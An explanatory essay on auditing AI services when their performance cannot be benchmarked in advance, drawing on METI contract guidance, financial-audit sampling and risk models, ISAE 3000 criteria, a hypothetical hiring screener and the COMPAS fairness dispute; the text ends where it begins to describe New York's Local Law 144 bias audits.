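# Auditing AI systems when performance cannot be benchmarked in advance

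## Why the performance of an AI service may be unknown before it is used

An audit is an independent, evidence-based examination of something against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The auditee is the organisation whose system or process the auditor examines. The report goes to people such as lenders, customers or regulators, who rely on it because they cannot check the matter themselves. In an audit of a company's accounts, for example, the auditor uses evidence such as contracts, invoices and bank confirmations to form an opinion on whether the financial statements follow accounting standards. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives readers of the report.

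Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) apply these roles to artificial intelligence in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, which they wrote for a study group at the University of Tokyo. Some of the group's members came from the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu. They say an AI auditor must be independent of the auditee and understand auditing, the industry, AI, law and ethics, which in practice requires a team. The auditor and auditee must also agree on what the audit should establish, such as fairness, transparency, safety, security or privacy. To assess safety, for example, the auditor checks whether the system could harm its user and whether it halts properly when something fails. The two sides must also agree on whether the auditor will examine the service itself or the provider's controls, which are the rules and procedures an organisation uses to prevent, detect or correct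 errors. Ema and colleagues warn that the result will disappoint someone without that agreement.

An AI service includes more than its trained model, which turns an input into a prediction or a text. The model runs inside a program, which needs an operating system, databases and servers, often supplied by a cloud provider. Cameras, microphones or screens connect the program to people, and an organisation supplies staff and sets rules. Ema and colleagues count all these layers, and the training data, as possible subject matter for an audit. They note that in biometric authentication, the quality of the camera can affect the performance of the whole system. Any part that can change the service's behaviour is a component, so even a correct figure for the model's accuracy does not show how well the service performs.

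### Software written to a specification and systems learned from data

A payroll program is easy to test in principle. Written rules for tax and overtime determine one correct output for each input, and a tester compares that output with what the program returns. Ordinary system audits likewise rely on business requirements that define the correct answers in advance.

A machine learning system gets its rules from data instead of having developers write them. Developers collect raw data, clean it and often label each item with the right answer. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model captures regularities in those examples. The developers put the parameters into a second program, which applies them to new inputs. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) based its advice to companies on this difference from ordinary software.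 Its *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* (2018), a set of non-binding guidelines for contracts on AI and data, describes ordinary software development as deductive, going from rules to a program, and machine learning as inductive, going from observed cases to a rule.

When a vendor and a buyer sign a contract for a machine learning system, nobody can say whether the available data will yield a model of the wanted accuracy, or how the finished model will behave on inputs outside the training data. In STORIA Law's *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, a member of METI's drafting committee stresses that the vendor doesn't know either and is not withholding information from the buyer. Much of an auditor's work is obtaining facts that the auditee has and outsiders lack. Before an AI service is used, the auditee may not have the facts about its performance, so someone has to produce them.

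Statistical learning assumes that inputs in use will follow the same probability distribution as the training data, and a model may fail where the two differ widely. It may also be unable to infer events too rare to be reflected in the training data. Since every training set has some statistical bias, METI regards some error on unknown data as unavoidable. The average error can be measured beforehand only on existing inputs, but performance in use depends on the average error over the inputs that the service will receive.

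The cause of disappointing results is also hard to find. It may be the data, a setting that the developers chose by hand (such as the number of training passes) or a programming error, and METI doubts that engineers can always tell which. Sometimes they can, for example when people have mislabelled the training data. Often the practical course is to change the data, train again and check whether the results improve.

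The difference between learned systems and ordinary software is one of degree, as METI concedes in a footnote, because ordinary software also meets inputs for which nobody can easily guarantee its performance. Engineers can also put a fail-safe around a model to limit what the whole system does, whatever the model returns. But a learned system often has no specification from which a tester could work out the correct output for an unforeseen input, as a tester usually can with ordinary software.

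### Contracts for a result that nobody can predict

A software contract normally specifies what the vendor will deliver and how the buyer will check it on acceptance. Since neither is easy to specify for a machine learning system, METI recommends developing it in four phases, each with its own contract, so that the parties can stop after any phase.

| Phase | Purpose | Usual deliverable | Contract |
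|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Check on a limited amount of data whether a model looks feasible | Report | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Proof of concept | Check whether a training dataset can yield a model of the accuracy the buyer wants | Report or pilot model | Trial agreement |
| Development | Produce the trained model | Trained model | Software development agreement |
| Additional learning | Train the delivered model further on new data | Retrained model | Varies; may form part of a maintenance agreement |

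During assessment, the buyer provides data that it can easily supply, and the two sides discuss which business problem the model should solve and which indicator would show success. METI leaves these choices to the buyer, with the vendor's help, and estimates that the discussions can take months. In the proof of concept, the vendor may replace one part of an existing system with a pilot model and measure its performance in a simulated or real setting. In practice, the phases overlap. The committee member at STORIA Law thinks having exactly four phases is unimportant, as long as the parties continue while success looks likely and stop when it does not. For every phase, METI prefers a contract for services to a contract for a finished work. Under a contract for services, the vendor owes professional care.

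Buyers who have paid a large sum do not like to hear that performance cannot be guaranteed, and the most common question at the lawyer's seminars is whether there can really be no guarantee at all. METI's fallback is for the vendor to guarantee a certain level of performance on known evaluation data. The vendor and buyer agree on the test conditions and on a set of test cases that the vendor has not used in training.

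An auditor could verify such a promise fairly easily. But the promise covers only those cases, and its value to the buyer depends on how closely they resemble future cases, which is uncertain. METI would therefore normally have the buyer prepare the test data, at its own cost and responsibility, because usually only the buyer can tell whether the data reflect the risks of its business. In one of METI's examples, a machine maker supplies pictures of its products, and a vendor trains a model on them to find scratches. If the pictures were taken under ideal conditions, the accuracy measured on them may not hold on a factory floor, where various kinds of noise get into the images. So the parties have to test the model again under site conditions before they install it.

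The typical contract has changed since then. METI wrote the 2018 guidelines for a market of recognition systems, centred on model development. Generative AI spread from about 2022, and many firms that knew little about AI began buying services built on someone else's model. For these firms METI issued *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), a checklist for contracts on the use and development of AI, which supplements the guidelines. In METI's view, the earlier points about completion and performance guarantees still hold where the vendor develops a model itself. Where the vendor develops a whole system around a model, the design may have to allow for the model's uncertain outputs, and METI thinks it reasonable in some cases for the vendor to answer for the system even though the model is unpredictable.

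Firms that subscribe to a ready-made AI service often do so under contracts with broad disclaimers. METI warns that outputs may be inaccurate or false even under a warranty, so people have to check them as the use requires. The ministry treats this human monitoring as part of how a provider runs an AI service, which makes the reviewers a component of the service. Buyers may also be unable to learn whose model the service uses, since vendors sometimes cannot disclose details of their own suppliers.

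### Unknown level, disputed measure, missing pass mark

A vendor and a buyer can agree between themselves on what to measure and what score is good enough, but an auditor's conclusion must also mean something to people who were not part of that agreement. In an audit, saying that an AI service has no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring rule) can mean any of three things. The level of performance may be unknown even though everyone accepts the measure. The measure itself may be disputed. Or people may agree on the measure, and even know the result, but no one has set a passing score.

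An unknown level of performance, a dispute about how to measure it, and a missing pass mark need different remedies. More testing helps with an unknown level, but it does not settle a dispute about the measure, since the tester can simply report both figures. A missing pass mark must be set by someone with the standing to do so. An auditor who has no agreed measure or no pass mark lacks what the profession calls suitable criteria, however good the test data.

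All three appear in the report by Ema and colleagues, an early attempt to explain in auditors' terms why AI audits are hard. The study group met about once a month from June 2022 and interviewed experts. It did not try out an audit, so the five sources of difficulty it lists are informed judgement, not field findings.

One reason is the complexity of the technology, which mostly affects whether the level of performance can be known in advance. AI systems have no single predefined output for each input, and their logic is often opaque. Random elements in training mean the same method can produce different models. Some services continue to learn in use, so the auditor's measurement may be out of date by the time anyone reads the report, and a changed output may reflect either new learning or a bug.

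Performance standards are also difficult to set. The group's main example is fairness, because its measure is disputed. Individual fairness requires a system to treat people alike regardless of which group they belong to, while group fairness compares results between groups, such as men and women. The two were not designed to be met together, so an auditor who picks one takes a side in the dispute. Accuracy can also conflict with accountability, because the models that predict best may be the hardest to explain.

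Ema and colleagues found that, as of September 2023, there were no general AI-specific standards for auditors' qualifications or quality management, and no standard audit procedures. Auditors had to design their own tests and judge the results themselves, so there might be no pass mark even when the measurement was sound.

The two remaining difficulties are more practical. First, an AI service may depend on outside developers and their subcontractors, on public software libraries, and on firms that collect or label data. The auditee's contracts may make these suppliers hard to examine, and it is unclear who would pay. Second, the supply of audits does not match the demand. Few people have the required range of skills, the auditor's liability may be out of proportion to the fee, companies have little reason to volunteer, and the public may expect more than an audit can conclude. Money and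 legislation could ease much of this, but would not reveal how well a given service performs.

### A service that screens job applicants

Ema and colleagues illustrate their points with a hypothetical recruitment service that makes hiring decisions from written applications and interview recordings. An audit would cover the model, the past personnel records on which developers trained it, and the cameras in the interview room. The auditor would also ask whether applicants know that an AI system is scoring them, and whether staff step in when the system cannot reach a decision. Although the case is hypothetical, it includes a difficulty that real employers face. They can later see how the people they hired turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have done.

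In a hypothetical example, a service screens 1,000 applicants and advances 200 to an interview. Suppose the interviewers judge reliably and find 150 of the 200 suitable, so 75% of those advanced were suitable. There is no ground truth for the 800 rejected applicants, meaning no real outcome to compare with the service's decision. If none of them was suitable, the service found every suitable applicant. If 450 of them were suitable, it found only 150 out of 600, or a quarter. The employer's records would be identical in both cases, so the employer could not use them to tell which was true.

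This situation is harder than the one METI had in mind. The scratch detector's performance on the factory floor is unknown until someone tries it there, but an inspector can then check the products it passed. The screening service could run for years, rejecting 800 people each time, and the share of suitable applicants it misses would remain unknown unless someone gathered information about the people it rejected.

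People may also disagree about which measure to use here. An employer with little time for interviews may care most about the 75%, while an applicant cares about the chance that a suitable person gets through. Ema and colleagues mention two common measures of group fairness that require different data. Statistical parity requires that the same share of each group advance, which an auditor can check from a list of decisions and each applicant's group. Equalized odds requires that suitable applicants advance at the same rate in every group, and that unsuitable applicants also advance at the same rate in every group. Checking this directly requires the 800 outcomes that nobody has. Auditors may be tempted to choose a measure because the records support it.

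Even if everyone agreed to measure the service by the share of suitable applicants it finds, and someone managed to estimate that share at 90%, the auditor could not yet say whether the service had passed. Ema and colleagues point out that employers have wide discretion over whom they hire and by what criteria, and conventional recruitment has no uniform standard of fairness from which an auditor could take a passing threshold.

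## How financial and process audits work, and where AI differs

An auditor of financial statements has accounting standards that define a correct entry and records of events that have already happened. The auditor of the recruitment service has neither, and the later steps of a financial audit depend on both. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes with federal inspectors general, divides an audit into planning, internal control, testing and reporting. It also gives figures for many of the auditor's decisions, so a reader can follow an audit in numbers.

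### From risk assessment to opinion

During planning, the auditor learns how the agency works and where its accounts are most likely to be wrong. An allowance for future loan losses is riskier than a count of cash because it depends on management's judgement. The auditor also estimates what some figures should be. If the number and mix of staff have barely changed and everyone received a 5% raise, payroll should have grown by about 5%, and the agency has to explain any large difference.

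The auditor then decides how large an error has to be to matter. An error is material if it is substantially likely to influence a reasonable reader of the statements. Under GAO's guidance, auditors generally set materiality at 3% of total assets or total expenses, whichever is greater. For an agency with $1 billion in expenses and smaller total assets, that is $30 million. For a single account they generally use a third of this, $10 million, because errors may turn up in several accounts and tests are imprecise. They can normally ignore errors below 5% of the $10 million, or $500,000. These percentages are conventions, and auditors may depart from them if they document why. An amount too small to matter as an honest mistake can still be material if it results from fraud.

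The auditor next tests the agency's controls. Suppose an authorised person has to approve and initial every invoice. The auditor samples the invoices and counts those without initials. If there are few enough, the auditor relies on the control and checks the amounts themselves less. A missing initial is a deviation from the control, but the payment may still have been correct, according to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

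The auditor checks the amounts directly by tracing a sample of entries to evidence such as contracts and delivery notes, and by repeating the calculations (re-performance). For a salary payment, the auditor applies the pay rate and the tax rules to the hours worked. The same inputs and rules always give the same result, so a difference means someone made an error.

The auditor also has to allow for errors in the items outside the sample. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is a twentieth of the items, the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all of them. The auditor adds the projections from every account to the errors found in other ways, allows for what the tests may have missed, and compares the total with materiality.

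If the total misstatement is low enough and the evidence is sufficient, the auditor gives the opinion that the financial statements are fair in all material respects. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can disclaim, or decline to give an opinion. For agencies whose accounts are not yet fit to audit, GAO suggests that the auditor plan over several years towards a future opinion.

### The audit risk model

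Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks it down into three risks. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it. Auditors often write the relationship as a product:

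audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them, because they depend on the company. So the auditor picks a target for audit risk and solves for detection risk. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 100% and a control risk of 50%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%, so the auditor needs tests that would catch at least 90% of material errors. If the controls do not work at all, control risk is 100% and the tests can miss at most 5% of material errors.

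The sampling standard further divides detection risk between the sample and other checks, such as the payroll comparison. If the other checks would miss a material error 30% of the time, the sample in the first example can be smaller because it is allowed to miss the error 33% of the time.

The PCAOB warns that the audit risk model is not a complete formula, and its percentages are judgements. Multiplying them also treats the risks as independent. That could be a poor assumption for an AI service if a second AI model reviews the first one's outputs and the auditor uses a third to grade them. If all three learned from similar data, they may share blind spots, and multiplying the percentages would understate the risk.

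Suppose the auditor is checking whether the recruitment service rejects many suitable people, and that inherent risk is again 100% and control risk 50%. Without information about the rejected applicants, no test can detect this error. Detection risk is therefore 100%, however many hired employees the auditor examines, and audit risk is 50%, ten times the target.

Financial auditors face a similar problem, since they cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones. But they can sample shipping documents and look for shipments with no recorded sale. The employer in the example has no equivalent of a shipping document for the 800 people it turned away.

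### The sample of 59 clean items

Suppose an auditor will tolerate errors in at most 5% of items and hopes to find none in the sample. If exactly 5% of the items are wrong, each item drawn at random has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each item, and for 59 items

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

A random sample of 59 items from a population with 5% errors would contain no errors slightly less than one time in twenty, and even less often if the error rate were higher. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the population is wrong. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the share of items that are right.

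The published figures are nearly the same. GAO gives 58 items for 95% confidence, where the chance is just over 5%, and the PCAOB uses 60 in its example. GAO's tables use 90% confidence for tests of controls because the auditor usually learns about the controls from other tests as well. That level requires 45 clean items.

This test often fails good populations. If only 1% of items are wrong, there is a 45% chance of at least one error in a sample of 59. An auditor who expects a few errors can start with a larger sample, but has to choose its size beforehand. At 90% confidence, GAO allows one deviation in 78 items or two in 105. After a bad result, GAO does not let auditors add more items and judge the larger sample by the same table, because a second chance to pass changes the odds. A developer who reran an AI test until it passed, and reported only the last run, would be making the same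 mistake.

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the right answer for each item, that the population stays the same, and that the selection is random. An audit of last year's invoices can meet all three conditions.

An auditor of the recruitment service could draw 59 rejected applicants at random, but could not tell which of them were suitable. Under both the GAO manual and the PCAOB standard, an auditor who cannot check an item, for example because the papers are missing, ordinarily counts it as a deviation if no other procedure works. Applied to rejected applicants, this rule would fail every screening service, including a perfect one. Excluding rejected applicants would not solve the problem, because the auditor would then be testing only people the service had accepted.

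If the audit takes place before release, auditors also cannot draw a random sample of future inputs. The 95% confidence level then applies only to the sampling of existing inputs, not to the assumption that future inputs will resemble them.

An update to the model may also create a new population. GAO has auditors decide whether to sample an agency's offices together or separately. One sample may be enough if the offices share a control system, but if each office can change its controls, the auditor may need to sample each separately. The auditor of an AI service has to decide in the same way whether different languages, customer groups or model versions belong in the same population.

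Auditors can still use sampling when a service's outputs are random. If the auditor treats each use of the service as an item, 59 correct uses drawn at random support the same claim about the average error rate as 59 correct invoices. They do not show that the service handles any particular input reliably. To show that the service fails on one input at most 5% of the time, the auditor needs 59 correct runs of that input alone.

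Re-performance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure to check its result, loses more of its value when applied to AI. If an auditor submits an applicant's documents a second time and gets a different score, the auditor does not learn which score was right, and even matching scores may both be wrong.

### Process audits and levels of assurance

A process audit examines whether an organisation's controls are well designed and followed, not what its systems produce. A firm that runs payroll, data storage or software for other companies can hire one independent auditor and share the report with all its customers, who cannot each send their own. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), a framework for such audits from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), results in a report rather than a certificate. As arc42's *SOC 2* explains, a licensed accounting firm examines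 controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

According to A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, a Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report on whether they also operated effectively. Prog Leasing, a lease-to-own company, has a Type 2 report (2025) that covers all five SOC 2 areas for the twelve months to June 2025. It contains management's assertion, the auditor's report and a description of the system. KPMG, which sells this service, explains that the examination also identifies any deviations from the controls as designed.

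A report can cover fewer areas. The software firm Unravel Data's report covers only security. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI-based contract management, has a report that covers security, availability and confidentiality but not processing integrity, the area most closely related to whether outputs are correct. A customer can learn from it how the firm protects contracts, but not how often the AI misreads a clause.

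Management-system audits are another kind of process audit. The auditor checks whether an organisation has the policies, responsibilities and routines that a standard requires for managing a type of risk, and the organisation receives a certificate if it passes. Two such standards are ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. In a financial audit, good controls let the auditor check the amounts less extensively, but the auditor's opinion is still about the amounts. A management-system audit has no corresponding check of what the organisation's systems produce.

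For examinations of anything other than historical financial information, auditors have an international standard called ISAE 3000. Its definitions appear in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the edition for Malaysia. It has two levels of assurance:

- For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the controls operated effectively.
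- For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material misstatement.

The definitions set no percentage for either level of assurance. But even limited assurance has to be meaningful, which means it should raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

The level of assurance describes how sure the auditor is, not how good the system is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out in its proposal for auditing the leading AI companies. The paper also proposes a separate scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for such audits.

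ISAE 3000 also distinguishes between attestation engagements, in which the auditor checks someone else's measurements, and direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. An audit of a company's accounts is an attestation engagement, because the company has already prepared the figures. For an AI service that nobody has used yet, the auditor may have to produce the figures as well as the opinion, in which case nobody else has checked the figures.

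### Accounting and AI compared point by point

| Point | Financial audit | Audit of an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Standards and documents settle most entries; estimates are the main exception | Often missing, disputed or available only much later |
| Stability over time | The period is over and its transactions no longer change | The model, the inputs and the users can all change after the test |
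| Adding up errors | Errors are in money, so the auditor can project and total them | A wrongful rejection and a clumsy sentence have no common unit |
| Re-performance | The same inputs and rules give the same figure | A second run may differ, and a matching run may repeat the error |
| Timing | After the event | Often before release, when the cases that matter do not exist yet |
| Outside suppliers | A supplier's service-organisation report can serve as evidence | The supplier may not disclose its model, and its report may not cover outputs |

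Without a common unit, it is hard to define a material error. An auditor can count wrong decisions, but a count gives them all the same weight. Weighting each kind of error differently would produce a total that depends on who set the weights. Accountants also judge materiality by the common needs of readers as a group, and GAO's manual does not consider the effect on individual readers. Rejected applicants may never read the audit report. A fault that affects 1% of applicants may be immaterial to the employer even if it decides the outcome for those applicants.

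Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, give a hypothetical example of how an audit can miss a problem known only to a supplier. A news site buys a tool that adds interactive features to its articles, and the tool puts a poll in a story about a woman's death, asking readers how she died. The supplier knew that the tool favoured controversial polls and had banned certain words, but it had not retested the tool or told the news site. An auditor who examined only the news site would have found no record of the earlier problem. In a similar real case in 2023, a poll generated by Microsoft appeared beside a *Guardian* story about a woman's death.

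The contrast in the table is weaker for accounting estimates. An allowance for loan losses covers loans that may fail in future, so no document contains the right figure. Auditors examine how management made the estimate, how uncertain it is and whether there are signs of bias. But accounting standards specify how to measure the allowance, and later losses give some idea of how accurate it was, feedback that the employer in the recruitment example doesn't get.

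### Whether AI auditing lacks only the content

Some practitioners think existing assurance standards already provide the structure for AI auditing. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that ISAE 3000 and related standards settle who the parties are, how independent the auditor must be, what evidence an opinion needs and how to report it. In Brown's view, reinventing these rules wastes time, and the main gap is suitable criteria for how AI systems should behave.

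Brown's best evidence is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation systems. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. By Brown's account, the large audit firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but they had hardly any criteria for judging what the algorithms did, so each firm had to develop its own.

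Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* describes a similar approach from KPMG. In this approach, an AI audit follows the same steps as an ordinary IT audit, from scope and risk analysis to testing and reporting, and auditors don't need to wait for an AI standard. In the article's example, a fictional lender uses an AI system to approve or reject loans. The auditor examines the controls around the system and tests its outputs against criteria tailored to the case.

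Compact concedes that adaptable criteria can make audits inconsistent, and recommends using recognised frameworks and being open about which ones were chosen. An auditor assessing fairness would look at how the system defines and measures it, and how the system reduces bias. A lender could satisfy the auditor on these points and still turn down many people who would have repaid.

These authors have a commercial interest in the answer. Brown founded and runs BABL AI, which sells audits under ISAE 3000. The company also took part in the campaign for the Commission to use that standard. KPMG sells assurance too. When SOC 2 was new, the Journal of Accountancy wrote that one of SOC 2's purposes was to give accountants an opportunity to expand their services. AICPA & CIMA's *System and Organization Controls* now directs firms to guidance on the ethical risks of business arrangements with companies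 that sell SOC 2 tools.

Brown may still be right, and people who do not sell audits also take accounting as their model. Farley and Lansang, for instance, want the government to require AI audits and oversee the auditors. But Brown's statement that the framework held up under the Digital Services Act is a practitioner's judgement, and Brown cites no check of whether the audits found the faults that were there.

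The opposing view is that the analogy with accounting is misleading because it gives AI audits the authority of financial audits without the conditions that support it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI as part of larger systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that the audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Brown could reply that these findings result from researchers ignoring an existing profession, and the review partly attributes them to the youth of the field. The findings therefore show that AI audits often lack the structure of a financial audit, but they do not rule out adopting it.

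*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) leaves open how far principles from finance and other sectors can apply to AI audits. In its view, an audit succeeds when the auditor quantifies the uncertainty about some criterion and developers use the result to produce a model that passes. This is closer to continuous monitoring than to a financial auditor's opinion on a past year's accounts.

Besides criteria, Brown's own list of gaps includes how many outputs make a sufficient sample, how to treat variation between demographic groups, and what a material misstatement is when outputs are probabilistic. In accounting, auditors answer such questions with the risk model, sampling and the adding up of errors. These methods are part of an audit's structure because auditors use them to get from evidence to an opinion.

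Suppose a regulator ruled that a scratch detector may miss at most 5% of scratched products, and a recruitment service at most 5% of suitable applicants. Both auditors would then have a criterion. The detector's auditor could go to the factory, have an inspector examine random products until 59 scratched ones had been found, and check whether the detector had caught them all. For the detector, Brown is largely right that only the content was missing.

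The second auditor would still know nothing about the 800 rejected applicants, and so could not give reasonable assurance. A limited-assurance report stating that nothing had come to light would be true, but only because the auditor had no evidence that could reveal a problem. Neither following ISAE 3000 nor choosing a better criterion would provide that evidence.

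## Setting criteria when no common quality standard exists

Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, an auditor has to establish that suitable criteria exist, meaning requirements or measures against which the auditor can judge the system. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes in its guidance that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor cannot get round the requirement by offering less assurance.

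The claim "the system is accurate" does not meet this test. Take again the service that advanced 200 of 1,000 applicants, 150 of them suitable. "Accurate" could refer to the applicants it advanced, of whom 75% were suitable. It could also refer to all 1,000 decisions. In that case the figure is 95% if none of the rejected applicants was suitable, and 50% if 450 of them were. A better criterion might read:

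> Two recruiters, working separately and without seeing the service's decisions, read a random sample of all applications for warehouse jobs from January to June. The service advanced at least 90% of the men and at least 90% of the women whom both recruiters consider qualified under the published job requirements.

| Characteristic | "The system is accurate" | The rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
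| Relevance: the result helps readers decide | An employer cannot tell whether the service loses good applicants | The result is the share of qualified applicants who get through |
| Completeness: nothing is missing that could change readers' decisions | Rejected applicants and differences between groups may be left out | Both are included, though only for one kind of job and for sex |
| Reliability: different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Auditors could report 50%, 75% or 95% | The applicants, the judges and the calculation are fixed |
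| Neutrality: the result is free from bias | The vendor can pick the most flattering meaning | The recruiters do not know what the service decided |
| Understandability: readers know what the result means | Each reader supplies a different meaning | At least nine in ten qualified applicants get through |

The rewritten criterion covers only whom two recruiters consider qualified on paper, and no longer who would do well in the job. If the developers trained the model on decisions by similar recruiters, the service could pass by repeating their prejudices. ISAE 3000 allows an audit of one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may then have to make clear that it does not cover the rest. Someone also still has to justify the 90% figure.

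### Where a pass mark can come from

The easiest source of criteria is the provider. A vendor that advertises a detection rate has already given the auditor a claim to check, as METI's fallback guarantee on known data does. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software firm Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination, in which the vendor works out which risks it wants to reduce and therefore which criteria apply. However, vendors can leave out any criteria they would fail. The screening vendor could promise that 75% of the applicants it advances will be suitable, but promise nothing about those it rejects.

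ISAE 3000 partly addresses this problem by treating an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users of the report helped to select the criteria. When criteria are written for a single engagement, it is desirable for the users, or the party that hired the auditor, to acknowledge that they are suitable. This acknowledgement means little if it comes from a vendor that hired the auditor. An employer buying the service could give a more useful one, but rejected applicants would still have had no say.

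Comparing the service with an existing process avoids the need for an absolute standard. The employer could require the service to find at least as large a share of qualified applicants as its own recruiters do. Someone would then have to measure the recruiters on the same applications, using the same definition of success. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for firm comparisons. It recommends that researchers specify which population the human participants represent, give people and models comparable tasks, and report the uncertainty in both results.

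The uncertainty in comparing a service with human recruiters is easy to underestimate. Suppose recruiters find 70 of 100 qualified applicants, and the service finds 75 of another 100. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the auditor could not conclude that the service is better, or even that it is no worse. A comparator can also set too low a standard. A service that matches biased recruiters passes, and outsiders may never learn how biased the recruiters were, since employers do not have to publish bias figures for human reviewers.

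Another approach is to work back from the harm that an error does. Richard Jackson of the audit firm EY makes the point in the same article by comparing AI that books a holiday with AI that performs heart surgery. For a factory, the calculation can be quite simple. Suppose 10% of products have scratches, each scratched product that reaches a customer costs the maker $50, and the maker will accept an average loss of 10 cents per product made. If the detector misses a share *m* of the scratched products, then

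average loss per product = 0.10 × *m* × $50 = $5*m*

and *m* can be at most 2%. If only 5% of products have scratches, the detector may miss 4% of them. The tolerance therefore has to be recalculated when the production line changes. For the recruitment service, the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody has an agreed price for a wrongful rejection, and whoever sets one largely decides the pass mark.

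Criteria set by law have more authority than a vendor's promise or an auditor's estimate, and ISAE 3000 presumes them suitable unless something indicates otherwise. To judge whether a law is specific enough, ICAEW suggests that the auditor ask whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. If so, management has to write down how it applied the law and why, and the auditor's opinion refers to that document as well as to the law.

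If none of these provides a number, the auditee and its customers can agree on a provisional threshold before anyone runs the test, so that the auditee can't choose a pass mark just below its score. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model version that gives the best-looking result. The parties therefore also have to fix the data, the version and the calculation in advance. Even then, the threshold is a guess, and the parties will be tempted to revise it after a narrow failure. When criteria serve a special purpose like this, the report has to warn readers that the results may not be suitable for other purposes.

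### The COMPAS dispute

Two precise, reasonable criteria can lead to opposite verdicts. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who faced new charges within two years.

| Outcome and rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
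|---|---|---|
| New charge, rated medium or high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New charge, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new charge, rated medium or high risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new charge, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica looked at defendants who had no new charge. COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants in this group (805 of 1,795) as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants (349 of 1,488). This share is the false positive rate, and by that measure Black defendants fared much worse.

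Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, found that among defendants rated medium or high, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new charge. By this measure, called calibration, the score was about equally reliable for both groups.

Both calculations are correct. They conflict because the groups had different rates of new charges in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Calling a medium or high rating a flag, one can write the false positive rate as a product:

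false positive rate = (people charged ÷ people not charged) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × (right flags ÷ people charged)

The repeated terms cancel, leaving wrong flags divided by people not charged. For Black defendants the product is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. Calibration keeps the middle factor about equal. If the score also flags the same share of future offenders in each group, the last factor is equal. The false positive rates can then match only if the groups have the same rate of new charges or there are no wrong flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

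A court could equalize the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it flags a Black defendant. But a flag would then mean a greater risk for Black defendants than for white ones, which calibration rules out. The outcome measure is also a problem because it counts new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If police detect offences more readily in some neighbourhoods, that difference affects both sides' figures.

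An auditor who was asked whether COMPAS is "fair" could therefore have defended either answer. A legislature or a court should choose the measure, but the auditor can insist that the criteria name the measure and who chose it, and can report the result under the competing measure as well.

### New York's bias audits

A legislature can choose a measure without saying what result is acceptable. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

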